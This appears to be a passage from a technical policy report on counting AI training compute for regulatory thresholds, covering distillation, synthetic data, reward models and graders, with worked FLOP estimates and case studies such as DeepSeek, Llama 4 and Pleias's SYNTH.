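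The count can also change when a developer replaces a real environment with a simulated one. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine, in a run that took about 12 hours and made about 64,000 search requests. With a commercial search engine, the requests would have cost money but added no FLOP to the developer's count. To save money, the researchers had another language model write the search results, so each request required forward passes on their own chips. If the count includes everything generated for training, the total is higher with the simulated search engine, even though the trained model plays the same role in both cases.

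The chips running the simulated search engine were busy while the model generated rollouts but mostly idle while it learned from them. The researchers suggest sharing one such server among several training runs, which would waste less chip time. The developer would then need a record of each run's requests to divide the server's chip-hours among the models.

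## Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's compute?

A distilled model learns from another model, the teacher, whose training may have taken far more compute. DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, according to Epoch AI. Its training compute is 3% of BERT's if BERT's own training is excluded, and 103% if it is included.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

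In ordinary pretraining, a model that reads "The capital of Australia is" learns from one correct answer, the word that came next in the text. In distillation, the teacher reads the same words and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana". Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

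loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. One common explanation for why distillation works is that the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

People also use "distillation" for training on text that a teacher generated. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for example, uses "distilled" for the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. DeepSeek trained these students on R1's text without its probabilities, so this was ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data. A developer normally needs the teacher's weights to get a full set of probabilities, but anyone who can use a model can collect its text.

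### Three costs

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formulas for training the student and running the teacher. The teacher's own training follows from 6ND:

student training = 6 × student size × student's tokens

teacher's forward passes = 2 × teacher size × student's tokens

teacher training = 6 × teacher size × teacher's tokens

The teacher's weights don't change during distillation, so it needs no backward pass.

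Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then distils it into a student with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, running the teacher's forward passes on the student's tokens takes 5 × 10^24, and training the teacher took 6 × 10^25. Training the teacher therefore took 200 times as much compute as training the student and 12 times as much as the forward passes.

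These proportions are typical. The teacher's forward passes take more compute than the student's training when the teacher is more than three times the student's size. The teacher's training takes more compute than its forward passes unless the student trains on more than three times as many tokens as the teacher did.

### What the forward passes add in practice

Several papers from 2026 measured or estimated the compute needed to run a teacher. In *PowerOPD* (2026), a teacher with 4 billion parameters helped train a student with 0.6 billion. Excluding the output layer, a forward pass over one batch took about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP for the teacher and 3.1 × 10^13 for the student. If the student's backward pass takes twice as much compute as its forward pass, the teacher used nearly three times as much compute as the student's two passes combined.

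Counting the teacher adds less compute when the teacher is closer to the student in size or runs less often. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) compared distilled and ordinary models at equal compute, counting the teacher's forward passes. The ordinary models could train on 1.42 to 1.44 times as many tokens. The rest of the distillation method added less than 10% to ordinary training compute, so most of the difference came from the teacher. If the comparison had left out the teacher's forward passes, the distilled models would have had roughly 30 to 40% more compute than the ordinary ones.

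In *PADD* (2026), a teacher with 7 billion parameters ran once for every eight forward passes by the student. *PADD* estimates that this added 26.5% to the compute for a student with 3.3 billion active parameters and 36.5% for one with 2.4 billion. Each percentage is one eighth of the ratio of the teacher's parameters to the student's active parameters, so the estimates compare the teacher's compute with the student's forward passes alone. Including the student's backward passes would make the percentages smaller. Measured training time rose by 20 to 23% for the larger student and 28 to 32% for the smaller.

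A teacher can also use chips more efficiently than a student. *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) found that a frozen teacher could run much faster by processing larger batches, with almost no extra memory. The teacher's share of chip-hours can therefore be lower than its share of FLOP, the opposite of what happens when a model generates rollouts.

#### Storing the teacher's outputs

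If the student trains on a fixed set of text, the developer can run the teacher once and save its probabilities. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes saving only those of the 100 most likely tokens at each position. The student's training loss was almost the same as with the teacher running alongside, and each step took 18.5 seconds instead of 25.9. Later runs could reuse the saved outputs.

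Saving the outputs also moves the teacher's work out of the student's training job. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) does not count the teacher's forward pass as part of online training when the outputs are already in storage. That is fair as a description of the job, but chips still performed those operations earlier. In the example with the 500-billion-parameter teacher, a log of the student's job would record 3 × 10^23 FLOP and omit another 5 × 10^24 from the teacher's forward pass.

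Storage doesn't help in on-policy distillation, where the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token. The student's answers change as it learns, so the teacher has to process new text at every step. For each answer, *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) counts one training update and two further forward passes by the student, plus one forward pass by the teacher. With the usual approximations, that comes to:

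(10 × student size + 2 × teacher size) × number of tokens

Erben and colleagues recommend counting a frozen teacher's forward passes but not its training. They class teacher probabilities as inputs made for a model in its current state, which other models can't easily reuse. That description fits on-policy distillation but not saved probabilities for fixed text, which don't depend on what the student has learned and can train any number of students. The forward passes should count in both cases, as rollouts do, because the developer ran the teacher in order to train the student.

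Sometimes the teacher is the student itself with extra information, such as a hint that the student won't have after training. The extra forward passes it runs as teacher count toward the model's training compute, but there is no separate teacher whose training could be added. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents*, compared ten methods of this kind with plain reinforcement learning on 12 combinations of task and model size. Training took longer than with plain reinforcement learning in 112 of the 120 comparisons. Only two methods improved average performance, and their training took 1.17 and 1.19 times as long on average.

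### Four ways to treat the teacher

Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model also releases students with 50 billion, 10 billion and 2 billion parameters, each distilled on 5 trillion tokens. The table shows four ways to count the family's compute. The two rows that include the teacher's training also include its forward passes.

| Treatment | Large model | 50B student | 10B student | 2B student | Sum |
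|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Count its forward passes | 6 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| Add all its training to each student | 6 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Divide its training among the students | 6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

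If the teacher ran separately for each student, the chips performed 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The models' totals add up to this figure if each student's total includes the teacher's forward passes but not its training. Adding all the teacher's training to each student's total counts that training four times, and dividing it among the students counts it twice, because the teacher's own total also includes it. If all three students used one set of saved outputs, the forward passes took 5 × 10^24 FLOP altogether, and that figure would also have to be divided among the students.

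The choice also determines which models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the students' totals include none of the teacher's training compute, only the large model exceeds the threshold. If each total includes all of that compute, or a third of it, even the student with 2 billion parameters does.

Casper and colleagues argue for counting the teacher's training because it is integral to what the student can do. Otherwise, a developer could train a very large teacher, keep it private and release a capable student with a small reported total. The teacher's 6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear in no released model's total. Any rule that covers only released models has this gap. The European Commission excludes teacher training, which leaves the gap open unless the teacher and student count as the same model.

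But adding all the teacher's training gives every student a higher total than its teacher, although the student is usually less capable. DistilBERT's 103% has the same problem. Someone who used these totals to predict capability would expect the students to be better than the model they imitate.

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students avoids that ranking but makes the totals unstable. If the 10-billion-parameter student were released first, its total would start at 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, then fall to 3.5 × 10^25 with the second student and 2.5 × 10^25 with the third, even though its weights had not changed. If the teacher also processed 10^15 tokens for customers, and the developer divided the training compute in proportion to tokens processed, each student's share would be only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

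Erben and colleagues doubt that any division of the teacher's compute could reflect what the student gained. An experiment might show that a particular teacher improved a student's scores, but nobody knows how to convert that improvement into a share of the teacher's FLOP.

Casper and colleagues would make an exception for models that anyone can download, because their compute is often unknown and everyone already has access to their capabilities. To prevent developers from exploiting this, regulators could still count a model that the same developer had released recently, for instance in the previous six months. Under this exception, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B would not count toward another company's student model, but would count in full if the teacher were an identical private model. That is reasonable for measuring what a company has added to freely available technology,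 but it does not help predict what the two students can do.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful evidence on what a student gets from its teacher's compute. The researchers trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments, they distilled six teachers into students of various sizes under fixed compute budgets. In another, they held the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and amount of training text. The formula they fitted to the results predicted the student's loss to within about 1%.

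The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one took twice as much compute to train because its developer chose a poor balance of size and data. Adding the teacher's compute would give the two students different totals even though they should perform equally well.

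A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because beyond a certain point the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. This effect is known as the capacity gap. If the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total, a developer who switched to a teacher trained with more compute could raise that total while lowering the student's performance.

Busbridge and colleagues next asked when distillation makes better use of compute than ordinary training. They compared the two with the teacher's forward passes and training each either included in the budget or left out:

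| What the student's budget includes | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| Neither | The teacher and its saved outputs already exist |
| Forward passes only | The teacher exists, but the developer has to run it |
| Training only | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its outputs many times |
| Both | The developer trains and runs a teacher for one student |

When the compute budget left out the teacher, distillation produced better students than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training caught up. Ordinary training always produced the better model when the budget included the teacher's training. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students.

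When the compute budget covered both training the teacher and running it, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because a larger one took too much compute to run. A developer following this result wouldn't train a 500-billion-parameter teacher just to produce a 10-billion-parameter student. When a teacher is that much larger than its student, the developer probably had other reasons to build it, which is an argument against counting all of the teacher's training compute as the student's.

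The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget of at least 10^25 FLOP. For students above about 10 billion parameters, roughly a third goes to each of student training, forward passes and teacher training. For students below about 3 billion, student training and forward passes take similar shares and teacher training takes much less. These are long extrapolations, since training the largest model in the study on the most data would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

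Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predict web text, so their results may not carry over to reasoning. DeepSeek reported that its small students of R1 did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. But R1 already existed by then, and in that case Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can do better than direct training.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

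Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI cites this as an example of a growing practice that compute rules miss because they usually count only the student model's training run.

The mid-sized model, Maverick, is a special case because Meta "codistilled" it, training the teacher and student at the same time. The teacher already runs a forward pass on each batch for its own training, so a student training on the same batch can use the teacher's output probabilities with almost no extra compute. Those forward passes are already in the teacher's 6ND, and adding them to the student's total as well would count them twice. If the developer in the earlier example had worked this way throughout, it would have avoided most of the 5 × 10^24 FLOP for running the teacher.

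Codistillation can also mean that two models learn from each other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both when each depends on the other's current state. By that reasoning, Behemoth's training wouldn't count toward Maverick's total if Behemoth learned nothing from Maverick.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Casper and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as a model distilled from the more powerful R1, and they criticise its famous cost of under $6 million for leaving out the teacher's training. DeepSeek's own papers describe a relationship that runs in both directions:

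1. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. It fine-tuned V3-Base to make V3, using reasoning examples that originated with an internal version of R1.
3. It trained the published R1 from V3-Base, not from V3, but V3 helped to prepare the data.

V3 learned from R1 through text, partly by way of intermediate models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's internal R1 model gave accurate answers that were too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and code on a mixture of R1's answers and ordinary ones, then used these models to generate training examples for V3. When DeepSeek tested the method on an older model, V2.5, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer became about twice as long.

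V3 also contributed to R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form and to judge whether some of the answers were correct. DeepSeek also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. V3 can accurately be called a student of R1 in its fine-tuning, but R1 got its pretrained weights from V3-Base.

If the internal R1 also started from V3-Base, its only new training would be the reasoning stages, and adding its full training compute to V3's would count the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining twice. The whole published R1 project cost about $294,000, or 5% of V3's $5.576 million, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. The internal version may have cost more or less, and if it started from an older base model, that model's pretraining would be an extra cost. The experiments that DeepSeek left out of the $5.576 million probably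 cost much more than the teacher did.

Treating every version of R1 as one model would also make the calculation circular, since the totals for V3 and R1 would each include the other. Listing each training run separately, with its starting weights, and counting it once avoids this problem.

### Students of a rival's model

Developers can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest, and Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. But Anthropic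 gives specific evidence, including request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Most of this was distillation through text. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Generating the text probably took little compute. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size or the length of the exchanges, but if Claude has 200 billion active parameters and each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.5% of the EU's threshold. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, counting the forward passes would rarely push a model over the threshold.

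Counting all of a teacher's training compute toward each student would ignore how much the student used the teacher. If Claude's training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, MiniMax and DeepSeek would both add that full amount, although DeepSeek had little more than a hundredth as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax did. A student may also have more than one teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

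Some developers may not know that their model has a teacher. DeepSeek found answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to train V3-Base. Denain and Wu mention a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but they give it little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

A developer that knowingly uses a rival's model can count the tokens it receives, but it doesn't know the teacher's size or how long the teacher trained. Erben and colleagues note that hardware estimates don't work either, because the developer has no access to the chips. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from the market price. If a developer pays $1 million and all of it is spent on H100s at $2 an hour and 10% utilisation, the money covers about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of forward passes. The true figure is probably lower, since the price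 usually has to cover other costs and profit. The price is even less useful for estimating the teacher's training compute, because a model costs the same to run whether it trained on 5 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

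## Should the compute that generates training data count?

Synthetic data is any training data that a model wrote or rewrote. Developers use it to train a student model on a teacher model's text. They also generate text that people rarely write down, such as step-by-step reasoning, and rework existing human writing to get more training value from it.

Some synthetic data is written from scratch. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, was trained mostly on textbooks that another model had written. Other synthetic data is made by rephrasing human documents. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) give an example in which their model turned a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method into a question and a short answer.

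Worked solutions are a third kind of generated data. For *It's All Training* (2026), a project by the AI developer Pleias, a model received a question and the Wikipedia passage that answered it, then wrote out reasoning that led to the answer. Models can also generate the tasks themselves. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rubrics.

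### The ratio of generation to training

Writing a token takes 2N operations and training on one takes 6N, but here the generator and the model that learns from it can have different numbers of active parameters. So:

generation ÷ training = (2 × generator size × tokens generated) ÷ (6 × model size × tokens trained on)

If the generator and the trained model are the same size and the developer trains once on every generated token, generating the data takes one third as much compute as training on it, as with rollouts in reinforcement learning. But the generator may be larger or smaller than the trained model, and the developer may generate far more or far fewer tokens than the model trains on.

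| Situation | Generation ÷ training |
|---|---|
| Equal sizes, every token used once | 0.33 |
| Generator ten times as large | 3.3 |
| Developer keeps one token in ten | 3.3 |
| Model trains on each token ten times | 0.03 |
| All three changes together | 3.3 |

These ratios apply only if all of the model's training tokens are synthetic. If only a fifth are, each ratio is a fifth as large.

The formula also leaves out the compute used to process the generator's input. To rephrase a 1,000-token document at the same length, the generator has to process the original 1,000 tokens as well as generate 1,000 new ones, which takes about twice as much compute as generating 1,000 tokens from a short prompt.

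Generating tasks takes little compute compared with training on them, because the model attempts each task many times. Suppose a generator as large as the model writes a task and rubric of 5,000 tokens, and the model then makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. By the 8N formula, the attempts take 1.28 million operations per parameter. Writing the task takes 10,000, less than 1% of that. If the developer throws away nine tasks out of ten, the share rises to about 8%.

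### Phi-4, SYNTH and SynPro

Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a 2024 Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Microsoft generated the data with GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. If GPT-4o had ten times as many active parameters as phi-4, the 25% figure would mean that phi-4 processed about 13 tokens for every token GPT-4o wrote. That could happen if Microsoft reused the synthetic text many times, mixed it with other data, or both.

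The ratio was much higher in the Pleias project. Its models generated SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and Pleias trained four small models on it. Across the project, generation took 10,804 H100-hours and training took 4,936, a ratio of 2.2.

Those totals include development work. Producing the final dataset took about 6,145 hours, which *It's All Training* divides equally among the four models, or 1,536 hours each. The main model, with 594 million parameters, took 843 hours to pretrain, so its share of the generation hours was 1.8 times its pretraining hours. If Pleias had trained only that model, all the generation hours would have counted toward it, and the ratio would have been 7.3.

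The formula explains about half of the ratio of 7.3. The main generators had 12 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the model, and the model was trained on the dataset about twice over, so the formula gives a ratio of 3.4 in FLOP. The rest could come from the passages the generators processed as input, text that Pleias discarded, or the low utilisation common when models generate text.

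The chip-hours exclude 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for training the generators. These calls produced 133 million tokens. Even if Gemini has 200 billion active parameters, generating those tokens would have taken about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, around 1% of the 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP that Pleias estimates for producing the dataset.

Yu and Xiong used much smaller generators and reused the text far more. Their method, SynPro, is meant for developers who are running out of human text. They gave a 400-million-parameter model only 0.8 billion tokens of web text. Two generators of about a billion parameters each reworked all of it in three rounds, one rephrasing each document and the other changing its format.

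A single round of generation took 10.9 H100-hours, four times as long as training the model once on the original text. But the model trained on 48 billion tokens in all, 60 times the original supply. Over the whole project, pretraining took 162 H100-hours, generation took 33, and training the generators took 26. Generation and generator training together made up 26.7% of the total. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the share was 19.2%.

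The table leaves out the training of the generators, which raises the same issues as the training of a teacher.

| Case | Generation ÷ training | Unit | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | About 0.25 | Compute, outside estimate | Probably a much larger generator, but many training tokens per generated token |
| SYNTH, whole project | 2.2 | Chip-hours | Large generators, little reuse, development included |
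| SYNTH, main model with a quarter of the dataset's compute | 1.8 | Chip-hours | Large generators, compute shared by four models |
| SYNTH, main model with all of the dataset's compute | 7.3 | Chip-hours | Large generators, compute not shared |
| SynPro, 400 million parameters | 0.20 | Chip-hours | Small generators, heavy reuse |
| SynPro, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.18 | Chip-hours | Small generators, heavy reuse |

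None of these is a frontier model. *It's All Training* lists models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Nvidia among recent releases that used rephrased text, but gives no compute figures for them. It also cites earlier research in which rephrasers larger than about 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns. If a rephraser of that size produced a fifth of the training text for a model with 60 billion active parameters, it would add less than 1% to that model's training compute. This estimate includes the compute the rephraser uses to read the original text, and assumes the model trains on the text once.

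Generating worked solutions can add far more compute. If a generator as large as the model produces ten solutions for every one the developer keeps, and the kept solutions make up a tenth of the training tokens, generation adds a third to the training compute. An outsider can't tell whether generation matters for a particular frontier model without knowing the generator's size, how much text it produced and how often the developer reused that text.

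### Discarded samples and public data

In the European Commission's example of its rule on discarded private samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those 10.

The European rules exempt failed experiments in data generation, so a developer who keeps one sample out of 100 counts the compute for all 100, while one who keeps none may count nothing. In Pleias's SYNTH project, roughly 4,700 of the 10,804 hours of generation didn't contribute to the final dataset, and the rules would probably exempt them as experiments. If Pleias had instead filtered the same text and kept a little of it, those hours would have counted as compute used for discarded samples.

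Pleias could leave out the other 6,145 hours too, because it published the dataset and the Commission exempts publicly accessible data. The exemption makes sense for a developer who collects trillions of tokens from the web and can't know which ones a model generated, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who generated its own data.

### Is synthetic text different from human writing?

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable data, private or not. They think such data resembles human writing because a developer can store it, train on it again later or use it for a different model. Human writing adds to a model's compute only when the model trains on it, and they would treat reusable synthetic text the same way. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital suggests counting the compute that generates it.

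Opponents of counting this compute also have practical objections. It is hard to check whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or to work out which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. The compute behind an example also depends on how many others the developer rejected, so two identical examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce.

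These problems are serious for an outsider but less so for a developer, who can log the generator's forward passes and report the total without working out the compute per example. The compute used on rejected samples also improves the training data. If the selection works at all, the best 10 of 100 samples should be better than the best 10 of 20.

Yu and Xiong's results give some support to both sides. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 2.2 billion tokens of web text and rewrites of that text, and averaged 55.8% on nine tests. An identical model trained on the same number of tokens, all fresh web text, averaged 55.6%. Counting generation would raise the first model's total by about 18% in chip-hours, although the two models perform about equally well. That is a reason to leave generation out when using training compute to predict what a model can do.

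But a third model, trained repeatedly on the 2.2 billion tokens, stopped improving at 51.7%. Generating new versions of the text closed the gap, which more training on the same text wouldn't have done. A count of the compute needed to build the better model from the available text therefore has to include the compute used to generate those versions.

Leaving out the compute used to generate training data can also make a comparison look more even than it was. *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH does better than filtered web data at equal compute. The main SYNTH model averaged 42% on multiple-choice tests, while models of the same design trained on Wikipedia text or educational PDFs averaged 25 to 26%. But the SYNTH model took 2,379 chip-hours when its share of generation is included, compared with about 945 and 1,019 for the others.

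SynPro is also a hard case for Erben and colleagues' proposed test, which counts inputs that depend on the model's current state. After the first round, Yu and Xiong retrained the generators to target what the partly trained model hadn't yet learned. The test would therefore count the second and third rounds but not the first, even though all three produced rewritten web text that other developers could use.

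In an experiment with the 400-million-parameter model, synthetic text closed 79% of the gap between repeating the web text and training on fresh text when it was targeted, and 52% when it wasn't. So most of the benefit probably didn't depend on the model's state, and a yes-or-no test can't account for this partial dependence.

### One dataset, five models

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a private dataset and trains five models on it. The table gives their totals in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

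| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out generation | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Add all of it to each model | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 46 |
| Divide it equally | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |

The Commission's annex has no rule for dividing the compute among models. Read literally, it requires the developer to add all of the compute to each model, which puts A and B over the threshold. Adding up the models' totals would then count the dataset's compute five times, but this doesn't matter when a regulator assesses one model at a time. Counting the compute in full also means that A's total doesn't depend on what else the developer trains.

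Equal division gives the right sum, but developers could exploit it, as they could with experiments. Training four tiny models on the same dataset would lower A's total from 13 to 9. The rule that Erben and colleagues propose gives the first row, which is stable but leaves the compute that generated the dataset out of every total.

Dividing equally also ignores how much of the data each model used. Pleias trained its smallest model in about 176 chip-hours, so an equal share of the 6,145 generation hours would make up 90% of that model's total. Pleias's mixture-of-experts model trained on only about 50 billion of the dataset's 80 billion tokens. A more accurate method would count generation only for the text each model trained on, plus a proportional share of the rejected samples. If model E trained on a fifth of the dataset, for example, generation would add 10^24 FLOP to its total rather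 than 5 × 10^24.

### Publishing the dataset just before training

In an earlier example, a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and fine-tuning and 3 × 10^24 to generate private text, so its model exceeded the European threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer had put the text online the day before training started, the exemption for public data would seem to apply. The total would then fall to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the model would be the same.

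The Commission's exemption doesn't specify who generated the data or when it has to become public, so the developer could rely on the wording. The Commission could answer that it meant the exemption for data of unknown origin, and this developer knows where the data came from. Publishing lets competitors train on the data, but a developer might accept that to avoid the heavier duties.

Under the rule from Erben and colleagues, compute spent generating reusable data doesn't count, whether or not the developer publishes the data. A developer can therefore lower its total by moving compute from pretraining into generating better data, which is the loophole that Casper and his co-authors worry about.

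A narrower exemption would close both routes. A developer would count the compute for all the data generation it carried out or paid for, whether or not it published the data, and leave out synthetic text that others had published. The date of publication would no longer matter, and nobody would have to trace the origin of text from the web. A second company that trained an identical model on the published dataset would still report a lower total than the first, so the totals would be better for judging what a developer did than for comparing what the two models can do.

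## Do reward models, graders and data filters count?

Developers rarely train a model on everything they generate or collect. They use other models to discard poor text, score attempts and handle images. Each of these auxiliary models took compute to train and takes more to run. Teachers and data generators are auxiliary models too, but a current pipeline may also include these:

| Auxiliary model | What it does | What the developer runs it on |
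|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores answers, after learning from comparisons between answers | Rollouts |
| Value function | Predicts the final score partway through an attempt | Rollouts |
| Model grader | Marks answers against instructions or a rubric; often an existing language model | Rollouts, or answers in a dataset |
| Data-quality classifier | Labels documents so that the developer can discard the worst | Raw web text |
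| Proxy model | Tries out a mixture of training data at small scale | A short test |
| Image or audio encoder | Turns pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can process | Images and recordings, in training and in use |
| Safety classifier | Flags harmful requests and answers | Users' conversations |

Epoch AI describes reward models as a large use of compute that legal thresholds miss. It notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the compute used for reward models probably goes into running them, since training one usually takes little.

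### Running can take more compute than training

Training a model takes three times as much compute per token as running it, so running an auxiliary model takes more compute than training it did once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. Auxiliary models easily pass that point when the developer makes them by fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of labelled examples.

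*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens and a classifier with half a billion parameters for labelling it. If the classifier processed every token once, that would take:

2 × (5 × 10^8) × (2.4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Fine-tuning a classifier of that size on a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP, 8,000 times less than the labelling. But training takes more compute than the labelling if "training" includes pretraining the small model that the developer started from. For example, one of the unnamed models in the European Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, about five times as much as the labelling.

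The labelling still takes only 0.06% as much compute as pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta had kept only a tenth of the text it filtered, the same classifier would have had to process 156 trillion tokens, adding 0.4% to the pretraining compute. Filtering can be a larger share of the compute for small models. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the compute for labelling the 24 trillion tokens.

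Published chip-hours for data filters are also low. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that a classifier based on a language model needs about 6,000 H100-hours to process 15 trillion tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text would take about 27 million. A simpler classifier, fastText, did the same filtering job in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs.

Proxy models take little compute to train and almost none to run. Training 500 of them, each with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens each takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the figure for Llama. They are experiments, because they affect the final model only through the developer's choice of data. The European exemption for research covers lessons that humans learned, so it might not apply if software set the data mixture automatically. The exemption for training auxiliary models probably would still apply.

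A large grader is a different matter. In an earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters generated 6 trillion rollout tokens and trained on half of them. The reinforcement learning took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the model's total to 1.1 × 10^25. Suppose a grader with 400 billion active parameters also processes every rollout:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Grading then takes more compute than generating the attempts and learning from them combined, and the total rises to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the grader on 150 million tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/13,000 of the compute used to run it.

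The compute used for grading depends heavily on how the developer uses the grader. If the grader processes only a 500-token final answer from each 10,000-token attempt, grading takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Grading takes more if the grader writes out its reasoning before giving a score. A grader that only gives a score uses chips more efficiently than a model generating rollouts, because chips can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Its share of chip-hours is therefore likely to be lower than its share of FLOP.

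### Preference training on Tülu 405B

The preference training of Tülu 405B, an earlier example, shows how Erben and colleagues treat auxiliary models. The usual approach to such training starts with a reward model. As *Tulu 3* (2024) explains, a reward model learns from pairs of answers by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The Allen Institute used a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It puts the following in place of the score:

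r = β × log(p ÷ p₀)

In this formula, p is the probability that the copy of Tülu being trained assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy assigns to it, and β is a constant. Training makes p/p₀ higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

To make the pairs, the institute had GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

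Erben and colleagues leave out the compute for the prompts, answers, ratings and pairs, because other developers could reuse them. They count the compute for the probabilities from the two copies of Tülu, which are useful only for training Tülu. At 2N operations per token for the frozen copy and 6N for the live one, 150 million tokens take:

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 0.001% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model the institute started from. Erben and colleagues nevertheless cite a resulting rise in average score from 58.2 to 61.2, and they acknowledge that compute is a poor guide to the value of such methods.

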